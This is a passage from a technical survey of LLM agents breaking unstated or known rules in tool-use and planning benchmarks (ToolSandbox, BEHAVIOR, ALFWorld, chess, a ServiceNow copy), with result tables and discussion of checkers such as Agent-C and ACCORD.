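| Simple planner works backward from the goal | 89.5 |
| Full planner searches for a valid order | 98.4 |

The last three set-ups use the same system, which translates the tools into PDDL, the planning language, and checks every call against a plan. They differ only in what produces the plan.

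Adding the rules to the prompt closed 47% of the gap between the plain agent and the full planner, so missing information accounts for a substantial share of this model's errors, even with clear error messages. But with these rules, the agent still scored 18.8 points below the full planner. Most of that difference probably comes from the planner working out the order of tool calls, because removing its other main safeguards, which check the source of each value and the final result, lowered its score by only 4.3 and 1.8 points.

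The simple planner ignores that one action can undo the effect of another. Suppose a user wants to text a friend and then turn off cellular service. Both actions are possible at the start, but the agent must send the text first. A planner that doesn't account for the loss of service could put the two actions in either order.

The language model did worse as a planner than as a plain agent with the rules in its prompt. One likely reason is that the planner had to produce a complete valid plan and got only one chance to repair it, while the plain agent could learn from each error as it went.

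Stronger models gain less from the full system, which raised gpt-oss-20b's score over all 120 scenarios from 52.3 to 81.2 and GPT-5 mini's from 72.4 to 86.3. Training can also help. *StateAlign* (2026) trained Qwen3 models on examples built around the current state of a task, and their ToolSandbox scores rose under two reward schemes.

### Remembering which tool came next

Writing the dependencies by hand is easy for a phone with four settings but not for a company with hundreds of tools. Tool-graph memory is meant to extract them from experience. It records successful attempts as a graph in which each tool is a node and each arrow shows that one tool followed another. The agent then receives suggestions for its next call based on these arrows.

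*Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (Hwang, Xuan and Kim, 2026) tested two versions of tool graph memory. ToolNet shows the agent only tools that have previously followed the last one it used. H-EPM keeps all tools available and suggests two, sometimes by comparing a summary of the current situation with summaries of past ones. Nine open models used memories built from 825 ToolSandbox scenarios and attempted each of 207 other scenarios three times.

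Neither version helped much. On a scale from 0 to 1, ToolNet lowered the average score by 0.019 and H-EPM raised it by 0.016. ToolNet made four of the nine models significantly worse and none significantly better. H-EPM significantly improved two, but needed 2.7 times as many calls to the language model. It changed the scores of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 by only 0.001 each.

GPT-5.1 scored 70.1% without any memory, slightly below the 73.0% that GPT-4o scored on the full benchmark in 2024. The test sets differ, but the lack of progress suggests that the overall score is a poor measure of how well newer models handle dependencies. The overall score also covers scenarios with missing tools, and the simulated user made mistakes in about 8% of conversations in the 2024 study.

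To find out where H-EPM's gains came from, Hwang and colleagues changed its suggestions and left the rest in place.

| Condition | Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | gpt-oss-20b | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.545 | 0.579 | 0.588 |
| H-EPM | 0.603 | 0.620 | 0.554 |
| H-EPM with random suggestions | 0.571 | 0.663 | 0.553 |
| H-EPM without suggestions | 0.602 | 0.633 | 0.598 |
| H-EPM with the correct next tool | 0.682 | 0.643 | 0.666 |
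| No memory, told to keep trying tools | 0.594 | 0.645 | 0.621 |

For gpt-oss-20b, random suggestions worked better than the real ones, and even better than correct ones. Telling agents not to give up before trying the available tools helped about as much as H-EPM, or more. In the scenarios that H-EPM turned from failures into successes, agents made about twice as many tool calls as before. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from persistence. Agents in ALFWorld had nearly the opposite problem, since they kept trying long after they should have changed their approach.

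The graph may work poorly partly because it records which tool came next but not why. After finding a contact, the agent should send the message if the phone has service and turn on cellular service if it doesn't. ToolNet's graph has one node for the contact search in both cases, which is a version of the state aliasing that makes ALFWorld's error message unhelpful. H-EPM's summaries could in principle separate the two cases, but on Mistral-Small its suggestion was correct in only 30% of the decisive turns in scenarios that improved.

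Agents still failed often even with perfect suggestions. Only 4% of these failures came from choosing the wrong tool. In the rest, the agent gave up without making a necessary call, called a tool before its prerequisites were met, or used the wrong arguments.

Hwang and colleagues had more success storing the same experience as written advice about what to do or avoid in a given situation. In one scenario, the graph never suggests looking up a holiday's date, while the advice leads the agent to do this first. Advice raised the average score by 0.029 with almost no extra calls to the model, and significantly improved four of the nine models. In the scenarios where H-EPM had made two of the models worse, advice also fixed every dependency failure. But it doesn't help reliably, and Ministral-3-8B's score fell from 0.631 to 0.539 with it.

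### Checking each call against formal rules

When the rules are known, a program can enforce them directly. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called Agent-C that does this. A developer writes ordering rules in a small formal language with terms such as "before" and "after", and Agent-C translates them into logic. Before a proposed call runs, a solver checks whether adding it to the record of past calls would break a rule.

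Their main example comes from τ-bench's online shop, where the agent must confirm a customer's identity before doing anything else. A customer asks to return a camera and gives an order number. An agent monitored by DynaGuard, a system in which a language model judges the output, looks up the order immediately and reveals its details. Agent-C's rule allows the lookup only if all of the following hold:

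- The agent has already looked up the customer by email.
- That lookup found a user, and the order belongs to that user.
- The order exists.

If the agent tries to look up the order too early, Agent-C blocks the call and has the model generate another. With open models, it can intervene while the model is still writing the call and replace only the offending part, but with commercial models it has to request a whole new call.

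| Model | Rules followed, no guardrail | With Agent-C | Utility, no guardrail | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

The 100% compliance follows from Agent-C's design, which doesn't let prohibited calls through. Utility is more informative, since a guardrail could reach perfect compliance by blocking everything. With the open model Qwen3-32B, utility in the shop rose from 25.5% to 53.3% with Agent-C but fell to 9.6% with DynaGuard. Utility counts only tasks that the agent completes without breaking a rule, so some of the gain may come from tasks that it previously completed by breaking one.

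Agent-C needs someone to know the rules in advance and write them correctly. The shop's policy lets customers identify themselves by email or by name and zip code, but the printed rule covers only email, so on its own it would block an agent that had properly identified a customer by name and zip code. Kamath and colleagues found that strong language models can translate written policies into the formal language, which reduces the work but still requires a written policy.

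A rule about order can also be too strict if it refers only to past calls. On the ToolSandbox phone, the rule "turn on cellular service before sending a message" would force an unnecessary step whenever service is already on. The actual precondition is that service is on. Agent-C can also express this kind of precondition, because its rules can check the current state of the tools if the developer gives it access.

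Agent-C mostly deals with rules that are not hidden. In another test, a customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account although they had paid by credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the relevant policy in its prompt and still tried to issue the refund. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a human.

### Pausing before a change

*ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's actions without requiring anyone to write the rules. It needs only a list of the actions that change data, which it can usually take from the tools' technical descriptions or have a language model compile. Whenever the agent proposes one of these actions, ACCORD pauses it and sends it to a second agent. The second agent looks for relevant facts in the trajectory and can gather new ones with calls that only read data. It then approves or rejects the action. After a rejection, the main agent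 reads the conflicting evidence and tries again.

For example, a user asks an agent to order the items on an emailed checklist, but the shopping cart already contains three other items. An ordinary agent orders everything in the cart. The order goes through, so no error message alerts it to the mistake. With ACCORD, the second agent looks at the cart first, and the main agent removes the extra items before ordering.

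An agent can read the current state without knowing which rules apply. On the ToolSandbox phone, the second agent could check whether cellular service is on before approving a message, but only if it suspected that this mattered. The need for service is easy to guess on a phone, but the rules are harder to guess in ALFWorld, where looking at the microwave doesn't reveal that the agent must hold the food while heating it. ACCORD also wouldn't pause before a search or a location request, because neither changes anything, even though ToolSandbox's settings can block both. Those failures usually do little harm, because the agent can read the error and try again.

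Jiang and colleagues tested ACCORD on ALFWorld and on AppWorld, the simulated collection of everyday apps. The baseline agent uses ReAct.

| Model | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, challenge | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 63.7% → 78.0% | 42.0% → 62.6% | 70.6% → 78.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.4% → 81.5% | 63.1% → 69.8% | 80.7% → 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.1% → 92.3% | 73.4% → 84.2% | not tested |

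Having GPT-5-mini criticize and revise its own actions made it worse on both benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues found that the model often rejected actions because of false assumptions about the environment. The second agent has an advantage because it can check such assumptions.

More of ACCORD's improvement comes from instructions added to the main agent's prompt than from the pause itself. These instructions tell the agent to explore first and to inspect content rather than guess it. With GPT-5-mini, they alone raised success on AppWorld's challenge tasks from 42.0% to 60.4%, and the second agent added another 2.2 points. On the normal tasks, the instructions added 8.3 points and the second agent 6.0. The second agent also adds model calls before every change, so the instructions are the more efficient addition on the harder tasks.

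Jiang and colleagues also examined 30 failed attempts by the baseline GPT-5-mini agent on each benchmark to see whether it had the information it needed when it acted.

| Cause of failure | ALFWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had not gathered the information | 8 | 11 |
| The information was in the trajectory, but the agent overlooked it | 20 | 10 |
| Other | 2 | 9 |

A simple text-matching program classified the ALFWorld failures and Claude Opus 4.6 classified the AppWorld failures, so the two columns are not strictly comparable. The samples are also small. But in half of the 60 failures, the agent had already read the information it needed but acted against it.

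## Formal plans and board games: breaking rules that are known

Researchers can measure how often agents break rules they know by stating the rules in advance, letting the agent look them up, or choosing a game whose rules are common knowledge. Violations in these tests can't be due to hidden preconditions.

### Checking a whole plan in a simulator

*Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is an early large test of this kind. It tested 18 language models on household tasks in two simulators, BEHAVIOR and VirtualHome. In the most relevant part of the test, the model reads the starting state, the goal and a list of actions, then writes a complete plan. It gets no observations along the way, so it has to predict what each action will change. The simulator then runs the plan.

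When an action can't run or is redundant, a program classifies the error by asking these questions in order:

1. Does the object allow this action at all? If not, the plan has an affordance error. One plan tried to slice a carving knife.
2. Is the intended effect already true? If so, the action is an additional step, such as opening a carton that is already open.
3. Do the preconditions hold? If so, there is no error.
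4. Did the unmet precondition hold at any earlier point? If it never did, the plan has a missing step. If it did, the plan has a wrong order.

Suppose a plan tells the robot to let go of a book it isn't holding. The plan is missing a step if the robot never picked up the book, but its steps are in the wrong order if the robot picked it up and has since put it on a table.

A "wrong order" error means that a condition required by a step held earlier but no longer does, usually because the plan itself undid it. In one VirtualHome plan, the agent fills both hands and then tries to plug in a lamp, which requires a free hand. The program labels this a wrong order because the hands were empty earlier. The name can mislead, since the obvious repair is to add a step that puts something down. Of the four errors, wrong order is the most direct sign that a model has lost track of the state. A missing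 step is more ambiguous. If a plan fails because a cabinet is closed, the model may lack the rule that the cabinet has to be open, or it may have the rule but fail to track that the cabinet is closed.

BEHAVIOR has 100 tasks, so each percentage point below is one task.

| Model | Plan runs | Goal reached | Missing step | Wrong order | Affordance | Additional step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 42% | 34% | 38% | 15% | 3% | 6% |
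| GPT-4o | 53% | 47% | 36% | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54% | 42% | 39% | 6% | 1% | 2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59% | 51% | 35% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| o1-mini | 65% | 56% | 17% | 7% | 6% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69% | 60% | 25% | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| o1-preview | 91% | 81% | 6% | 0% | 2% | 3% |

Unmet preconditions account for 45 of the 47 GPT-4o plans that didn't run. The plans that ran usually reached the goal too.

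VirtualHome was easier than BEHAVIOR. GPT-4o's plans ran in 81.3% of its tasks, missed a step in 15.1%, and had steps in the wrong order in only 0.3%. VirtualHome's reference solutions are shorter, averaging 8.8 steps compared with 14.6 in BEHAVIOR, and its rules are looser. For example, the agent needs a cleaning tool before it can clean something in BEHAVIOR, but VirtualHome doesn't check for one before washing.

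Li and colleagues also report overall error rates, but these differ within the paper. The introduction gives 19.5% for missing steps and 14.2% for additional steps, while an appendix gives 15.5% and 16.2%, so the results for individual models are a better guide.

### What the prompt disclosed

Whether the preconditions behind these errors were hidden depends on what the model had read. Li and colleagues write that their prompts give little detail about the actions, so a model has to guess the preconditions from common sense. But the BEHAVIOR prompt they print states most of the preconditions.

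| Action | Condition in the simulator | What the prompt states |
|---|---|---|
| Take an object from a cabinet | The cabinet is not closed | The rule, plus an example that opens a cabinet first |
| Slice | The robot has a knife | The rule |
| Cook | The food is in or on a pan; one hand is free | Both rules |
| Soak | The object is in a running sink or in a pot; one hand is free | The sink and the free hand, but not the pot |
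| Freeze | The object is in the fridge; one hand is free | The free hand, but not the fridge |
| Pick up | The object is small enough | Nothing about size |
| Release from the right hand | The right hand holds the object | One line gives the wrong hand; a later line gives the right rule |

A few preconditions are therefore hidden and one is garbled, but the common ones are visible to the model. In a related test, models listed the intermediate states of a task instead of the actions. Li and colleagues found that the models often left out opening a closed container before taking something out, even though the prompt included a reminder. In this test too, GPT-4o left out a step in more than a third of the BEHAVIOR tasks.

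Some steps may still be missing because the prompt left out necessary facts. It describes the starting state of only some objects, which Li and colleagues chose by comparing the start of a task with its end. If the prompt omitted that a relevant container started out closed, the model could not determine this.

Facts missing from the prompt probably don't explain most of the errors, though. With the same prompt, o1-preview, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, had a missing step in 6 tasks and GPT-4o in 36. o1-preview may also be better at guessing what the prompt left out, but the few omitted rules can't easily explain a sixfold difference.

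Feedback helped GPT-4o, but many plans still failed. In another experiment, the model could revise a failed plan up to three times. When a step was missing, the message identified the action that failed and indicated that another action had to come first, without naming it. The share of tasks with a missing step fell from 25.3% to 14.1%, and the success rate rose from 65.2% to 77.4%.

### Writing down preconditions and effects

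Li and colleagues also tested how well models know the rules when nobody states them. The model received the names and arguments of the actions, the vocabulary for describing states, and a task with its starting state and goal. It then had to write each action's preconditions and effects in PDDL. A score called F1 compares the result with definitions written by experts:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the model's conditions that are correct and R is the share of the correct conditions that the model included. A planning program also tried to solve the task with the model's rules.

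| Model | BEHAVIOR: F1 | BEHAVIOR: planner finds a plan | VirtualHome: F1 | VirtualHome: planner finds a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.8 | 39.0% | 34.1 | 91.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.9 | 67.0% | 46.7 | 68.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.9 | 82.0% | 48.9 | 80.5% |
| o1-preview | 69.5 | 89.0% | 48.0 | 72.4% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro had the lowest F1 in VirtualHome but the highest planning success. Missing preconditions can explain this, because they leave the planner with fewer conditions to satisfy, though the resulting plan may fail in the actual simulator. Li and colleagues found that models tended to leave object states out of preconditions.

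Some of the rules are hard to guess. In VirtualHome, the agent can plug in a device if it has either a plug or a switch. Most models included the plug condition but missed the switch condition, and the planner rarely succeeded in tasks that depended on this action.

In a small comparison, human annotators did little better than GPT-4o at this exercise, with an F1 of 52.9 against 50.0. But when they wrote action plans, 85.7% of the human plans ran, compared with 57.1% of GPT-4o's. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only seven tasks, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that people and the model knew the rules about equally well and that people were better at following them through a plan.

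### When the agent can look everything up

In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) removed most of the remaining doubt about what the model had read. They wrote 50 tasks in PDDL, had GPT-5 translate them into ordinary English, and checked the translations by hand. The English text states every action's requirements and effects. Three of the five task families are classics of planning research, such as stacking blocks. In the two new ones, the agent assigns hospital patients to beds or distributes traffic among servers.

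The researchers tested each model in two settings. In the offline setting, the model reads all the rules, the starting state and the goal, then returns a complete plan. In the online setting, it acts one step at a time and can call tools that return the rules, the objects, the current state and its past actions. A malformed command only produces an error message, but an action with an unmet precondition ends the attempt. They chose this rule to represent situations in which such an action would be unsafe, illegal or impossible.

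In one server task, the agent has to move all traffic to server 1 and switch off server 2. Server 1 can hold three units of traffic. Unit 1 starts on server 1, unit 2 starts on server 2, and unit 3 is unassigned. A server must be empty before the agent can switch it off.

| Action | Load on server 1 | Load on server 2 | Can server 2 be switched off now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | No |
| Remove unit 2 from server 2 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
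| Assign unit 2 to server 1 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Assign unit 3 to server 1 | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| Switch off server 2 | 3 | 0 | Already off |

The rule about empty servers never changes, but the agent's actions change whether the rule is satisfied. An agent that knows the rule can still break it if it loses track of the load.

In principle, an online agent should do at least as well as an offline one. It can collect the task, objects, rules and current state in four calls, then work out the whole plan, carry it out and submit the result. If the shortest plan has L actions, this takes 4 + L + 1 calls. The agent is allowed 20 calls or 3L, whichever is more, so it has enough. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues conclude that if a model does worse online, the environment isn't the reason.

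All four models did worse online. The table shows how many of the 40 solvable tasks each model solved. ReAct was the best online method, or tied for best, for every model.

| Model | Offline, direct prompt | Offline, best prompting method | Online, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 65.0% | 32.5% |
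| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% |

Most failures involved an unmet precondition. Offline, 46% to 64% of plans for solvable tasks contained an illegal action, depending on the prompting method, and these plans made up 89% of the failures. Online, an illegal action ended about two thirds of attempts. The new task families were not consistently harder than the classic ones, so unfamiliarity with the rules probably doesn't explain the failures.

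The offline results are the clearest evidence so far that stating the rules isn't enough. The prompt gave GPT-4o every rule and the complete starting state, but with direct prompting it still wrote an illegal action or an unusable plan in 37.5% of the solvable tasks. Asking it to reason step by step before answering reduced this to 20%, without adding any information about the rules. However, with only 40 tasks and one run of each, none of the differences between prompting methods remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

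The online results are harder to interpret because the agents rarely checked the state. Only 7.3% of actions followed a fresh query of the state. In 58% of the attempts that included any action, the agent never queried the state, although its instructions advised it to do so when unsure.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues argue that skipping state queries can't explain why agents did worse online, because offline models never query the state either. They suggest instead that agents are overconfident and commit to one action at a time before they have a complete plan. But an offline model gets the full starting state in its prompt, whereas an online agent that skips the query has only a summary of it. Some online failures may therefore occur because the agent didn't collect available information, rather than because of a hidden rule or a failure of memory.

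A second call to the same model to review each action barely helped. Illegal actions ended 66% of attempts with the reviewer and 67% without it. The reviewer read the same history as the agent and couldn't query the state, so it couldn't independently catch the agent's errors about the state. It also rejected so many proposed actions that 15% of attempts ran out of calls, compared with 0.6% without it. Offline, the search method Tree of Thoughts, which generates and scores several possible continuations of a plan, used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct prompt and lowered success for three of the four models.

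The agents also rarely noticed when the rules made a goal impossible. Ten other tasks had no solution, for example because both of a robot's grippers were unusable. The models recognized this in only 32 of 360 attempts. In the online setting, they usually kept acting until they broke a precondition.

The four models were old by October 2026, and the researchers deliberately excluded models trained to reason at length. The results therefore show what can go wrong when the rules are known, but not how often current models fail this way.

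### Small slips in long plans

A model doesn't need to be very bad at following rules to fail often in these tests. If it chooses a legal action with probability q at each step, and the steps are independent, a plan with n steps runs with probability

qⁿ.

In BEHAVIOR, GPT-4o's plans ran 53% of the time. At the reference solutions' average length of 14.6 steps, that implies a q of about 96%. o1-preview's plans ran 91% of the time, which implies a q of about 99.4%. Treating steps as independent is crude, but these estimates show how a difference of a few percentage points per step can separate a model whose plans fail to run about half the time from one whose plans rarely fail.

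The same mistake does much less harm in ALFWorld, where the agent can try again. Failure rates from tests that stop at the first mistake therefore can't be compared directly with those from environments that allow recovery.

Plans can be difficult for reasons other than length. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues point out that long plans for carrying balls between rooms repeat a simple pattern, while short plans for stacking blocks can be harder because achieving one part of the goal may undo another.

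### Illegal moves in chess

The rules of chess are well known. Yet Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) report in *AutoHarness* that illegal moves caused 78% of the losses of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, in a chess competition on the website Kaggle. That figure is a share of losses, not of moves. If one illegal move lost the game, a player who moved legally 98% of the time would get through 40 moves in only about 45% of games.

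Lou and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, had the same model write a program to check its moves. The program has two main functions. One proposes a move, and the other decides whether a given move is legal in the current position. The model improves them by trial and error:

1. The program plays ten copies of a game in parallel, for up to 1,000 steps. It stops when it makes an illegal move or crashes.
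2. The model receives up to five of the failed steps, with the errors, and writes a new version of the code.
3. If the checker approved an illegal move, the model revises both functions. If the checker correctly rejected the move, the model revises only the function that proposed it.
4. The system keeps earlier versions and chooses which one to improve next. It favors versions with a high share of legal moves but also gives others a chance, so it doesn't get stuck on one flawed approach.
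5. The process ends when every move is legal or time runs out.

During play, the language model chooses a move. If the checker rejects it, the model gets a warning and chooses again. Life-Harness's action checks also block bad commands before they reach the environment, but this checker focuses on legality and leaves strategy to the model.

Some of the games normally print a list of available moves, which the checker could copy. Lou and colleagues removed these hints so the model had to infer the rules from its mistakes and what it already knew. They tested the finished programs on 145 text-based games, including chess, checkers and Sudoku, with ten new runs of 1,000 steps for each game, and every move was legal. The main version of chess needed 64 rounds of revision, while more than half of the 32 games used in later tests needed fewer than ten.

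A perfect rate of legal moves doesn't prove that the programs contain the complete rules. A chess program that never allowed castling could also achieve this rate, because every move it allowed would be legal. The published procedure has no step for correcting a checker that rejects a legal move. ALIGN's filter for ScienceWorld had the same kind of fault.

The checker improved play, so it can't have been far too strict overall. The table shows average rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, in 16 one-player games.

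| Player | Average reward |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning | 0.635 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.673 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.707 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with the checker | 0.745 |
| GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning | 0.844 |
| Program written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no model during play | 0.870 |

In 16 two-player games, Flash with the checker won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2%. It won 64.8% against Flash without the checker.

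In the one-player games, the checker closed only about 22% of the gap between plain Flash and a perfect score. A perfect score may be impossible in games of chance such as blackjack, but most of the remaining gap probably comes from poor choices among legal moves.

The last row of the table comes from a version in which the program chooses every move itself. The model also received the game's reward as feedback while writing this program, and needed about 89 rounds of revision on average. So a model that makes illegal moves when it plays directly can write a program that plays legally and well. The model learned from many failed moves along the way, so this doesn't prove that it knew all the rules from the start. Once a rule is in the code, the program applies it the same way every time.

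### Losing track of the state

A hidden precondition is a gap in the agent's knowledge of the transition function T. An agent that knows T perfectly can still fail at state tracking, which means keeping an accurate picture of the current state s as actions change it. An agent might also know both T and s and still not apply the rule. Any of these three problems can produce the same invalid action, such as trying to take an egg from a closed fridge.

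Comparisons that held information fixed suggest that missing rules are often not the main problem. GPT-4o and o1-preview received the same BEHAVIOR prompt, but one made six times as many missing-step errors as the other. In the same games, GPT-5.2 scored 0.635 without extended reasoning and 0.844 with it, although Lou and colleagues don't separate illegal moves from bad strategy in those scores. Extended reasoning can help a model work out what each action has changed, but it can't reveal an unstated, arbitrary convention.

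Failure to track state is the most natural explanation for errors when a model has to write a whole plan without seeing any results. It fits wrong-order errors especially well, because the plan had usually undone a condition it later needed. It fits chess less well if the prompt shows the current board, because the model doesn't have to remember where the pieces are. If the model then moves a bishop through a pawn, it has failed to apply a rule to a position it can see.

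These errors also have different remedies. Stating a rule fixes a gap in T, while a reminder of the current state, like the one Chen and Chen tested in ALFWorld, fixes a mistaken s. A program that checks each action before it runs can catch all three kinds of error. This makes it useful in practice, but an agent's improvement after such a check is added doesn't show that the agent had been missing a rule.

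None of these three studies recorded what a model believed the state to be when it chose an illegal action. A small change to the online test of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues would reveal more. A successful action currently returns only a confirmation, but the environment could return the complete current state after every action without using up a call. If illegal actions then became rare, that would mean the agents had mostly been losing track of the state, whereas if they remained common, the agents were failing to apply rules they had read to facts they could see.

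## World of Workflows: actions that succeed and break a rule unseen

*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, January 2026) reports an experiment in business software that comes close to the test just described, in which the agent gets the current state after every action. The experiment compared agents that read only a tool's ordinary reply with agents that also received a list of what each action had changed in the database. Both groups had the rules in their instructions, but nobody told them that automatic processes could turn a permitted action into a violation while every tool reported success.

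The environment is a copy of ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage equipment, user accounts and support requests. It contains more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, which run automatically when a record changes. A business rule usually makes an immediate change, such as filling in one field based on another, while a workflow can have many steps and change several tables. The agent has 108 tools for creating, reading, updating and deleting records, but it can't see the workflows, and the tools' output doesn't show what the workflows did.

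### How one assignment breaks a rule

In the paper's main example, the agent has to assign two pieces of equipment, D and E, to user X. Under the instructions, nobody may receive equipment that requires a higher clearance than they have. X has clearance 4 and both items require 4, so both assignments appear to follow the rule.

| Event | X's clearance | X's equipment | What the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|
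| Start | 4 | A, B, C | |
| The agent assigns D | 4 | A, B, C, D | Success |
| A workflow finds that X has more than three items and lowers X's clearance | 3 | A, B, C, D | Nothing |
| Another workflow removes items that require more than X's new clearance | 3 | A, B | Nothing |
| The agent assigns E | 3 | A, B, E | Success |

The agent has two success messages, which suggest that the task is done. But X has lost both C and D, and has received E without the clearance for it. E would stay with X, because three items are too few to trigger the first workflow and the second runs only when a clearance changes.

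The agent knows the precondition, which is that the user needs enough clearance, but it doesn't know one of the effects of assigning a fourth item. In the planning formula for T(s, a), the agent's add(a) and del(a) are incomplete, so it applies a correct rule to an outdated view of the state. A closed fridge in ALFWorld stops the agent, whereas here the action succeeds and changes more than the agent intended.

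An agent that knew about the workflows would plan differently from the first step. X can't receive a fourth item without losing a clearance level, so the agent would have to take something away from X first or report that it can't do the task as given. The company could also have the software refuse any transfer that breaks the rule. The agent would then get an ordinary error, like the ones in ToolSandbox, instead of breaking the rule without knowing it.

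### Tool responses and audit logs

Gupta and colleagues call the ordinary reply a tool response. It contains a success message, an error or the record the agent asked for. An audit log adds a list of changed fields, each with its table, column, old value and new value. In the example, the log for the first assignment would list the drop in X's clearance from 4 to 3 and the removal of C and D.

Audit logs can be long. The paper prints the log for one update to a support incident, and it has 88 entries in four tables. The logs also record only the changes, not the rules that caused them. An agent that sees X's clearance fell still has to work out that the fourth item caused it. Gupta and colleagues point out that many companies wouldn't give an agent such logs, because they are slow and expensive to produce and often require special access.

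The main test has 50 tasks, five variations on each of ten templates. A task takes 13 actions on average. Experts wrote ten constraints for the tasks, such as not publishing a flagged article and not assigning a user more than three active incidents at a time.

For each task, let G be 1 if the agent reached the goal, or correctly reported that the task was impossible, and 0 otherwise. Let V be 1 if it broke a constraint at any point. Over N tasks, the two measures are

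task success = (1/N) × (sum of G),

success without a violation = (1/N) × (sum of G × (1 − V)).

| Model | Task success: tool responses | With audit logs | Success without a violation: tool responses | With audit logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 32% | 2% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 42% | 6% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 58% | 4% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 36% | 8% | 14% |

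Across the four models, agents with tool responses reached the goal in 59 of 200 attempts and broke a constraint in 49 of those 59. With audit logs, they reached the goal in 84 attempts and broke a constraint in 47.

Gupta and colleagues write that audit logs raised task success by up to seven times, but this is true only when counting tasks completed without a violation. On that measure, GPT-5.1 went from one task to seven and Sonnet 4.5 from two to 15. Opus 4.5 went from four to seven, which could easily be chance, especially as the tasks come from only ten templates. When violations are ignored, the largest increase in task success was Sonnet 4.5's, from 32% to 58%, or 1.8 times.

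The low success rates also don't show how often agents would break rules in a real office. The researchers built the tasks around actions that trigger violations, and told the agents to follow the steps in order rather than skip to the end result. If a task said to give a laptop to one person and then transfer it to another, the agent had to do both. This is a reasonable way to study a rare but serious failure, but it makes that failure much more common than it would otherwise be. Gupta and colleagues work at Skyfall AI, which develops AI for businesses, so they have some commercial interest in concluding that existing agents aren't good enough and need a better model of enterprise systems.

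### Why most tasks still failed with the logs

Even with audit logs, 163 of the 200 attempts missed the goal or broke a constraint, so missing information can't fully explain the failures.

The agent sees an audit log only after it acts, so it learns that the fourth item lowers X's clearance when the clearance has already dropped. It can still avoid repeating the mistake or try to undo it. But Gupta and colleagues found that agents generally didn't try to reverse violations, and often considered a task complete after a workflow had undone part of it.

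Agents also had trouble following the logs. In a separate set of 50 tasks, models read a finished trajectory instead of acting, and had to name the constraint it broke and the action responsible. GPT-5.1's accuracy rose from 4% with tool responses to 42% with audit logs, and three other models rose from between 4% and 6% to between 24% and 36%. When the trajectory contained only one violation, most models got 80% right with the logs, compared with 10% or 20% without them. Those trajectories averaged 53,000 tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word), while trajectories with several interacting violations averaged 109,000. So the models could usually find a single violation in the logs, but did much worse when the logs were longer and several violations interacted.

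These percentages need some caution. The single-violation results are all multiples of ten, which suggests they come from about ten trajectories. Some of the overall figures, such as 24.2%, are impossible with exactly 50 tasks.

Another part of the shortfall comes from impossible tasks, which an agent should have refused. The models were instructed to report such tasks, but none correctly identified one. According to *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, which later used the same benchmark, three categories of task are infeasible. If these are three of the ten templates, they account for 15 of the 50 tasks, and an agent that never refuses can't score above 70% on the stricter measure, however well it reads the logs.

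The comparison may also exaggerate how much information the agents lacked. Their tools could look up users and search tables, so an agent could probably have rechecked X's clearance before assigning E. But the agents took only 11 to 13 steps on average, fewer than the reference solutions, which left little room for extra checks. An audit log helps both an agent that couldn't have known about a change and one that didn't look. Separating the two would require a third group of agents, with ordinary tool responses and an instruction to reread the relevant records after every change. This would be cheaper than the logs, which made each task 1.6 to 2.9 times as expensive.

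### Predicting side effects

If an agent can't see side effects, it could try to predict them. Gupta and colleagues tested this with 67 sequences of up to five actions, for which a model had to write the audit log itself. They scored the predictions by intersection over union:

IoU = (changes that are both predicted and real) / (changes that are predicted, real or both).

Suppose an action causes ten changes, and the model predicts eight, six of which are right. The actual and predicted lists together contain 12 different changes, so the IoU is 6/12, or 50%. A prediction counts as right only if the table, the column and both values match.

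GPT-5.1 averaged 18%, and Gemini 3 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 averaged 22%. In the reverse task, models had to infer the actions from the changes. They named the right tool about 80% of the time, but got the tool and all its parameters right only 18% to 28% of the time.

Gupta and colleagues explain the failures by three gaps:

- The representation gap is a failure to keep track of which record is which. A model treats "User X" as a piece of text rather than as an entry with its own identifier, role and manager.
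- The dynamics gap is the lack of a model of what actions do. A model expects that creating an incident will change the incident table, but misses the entries that this adds to other tables.
- The causal gap is a failure to follow a chain of effects, such as from a fourth item to a lower clearance to a forbidden assignment.

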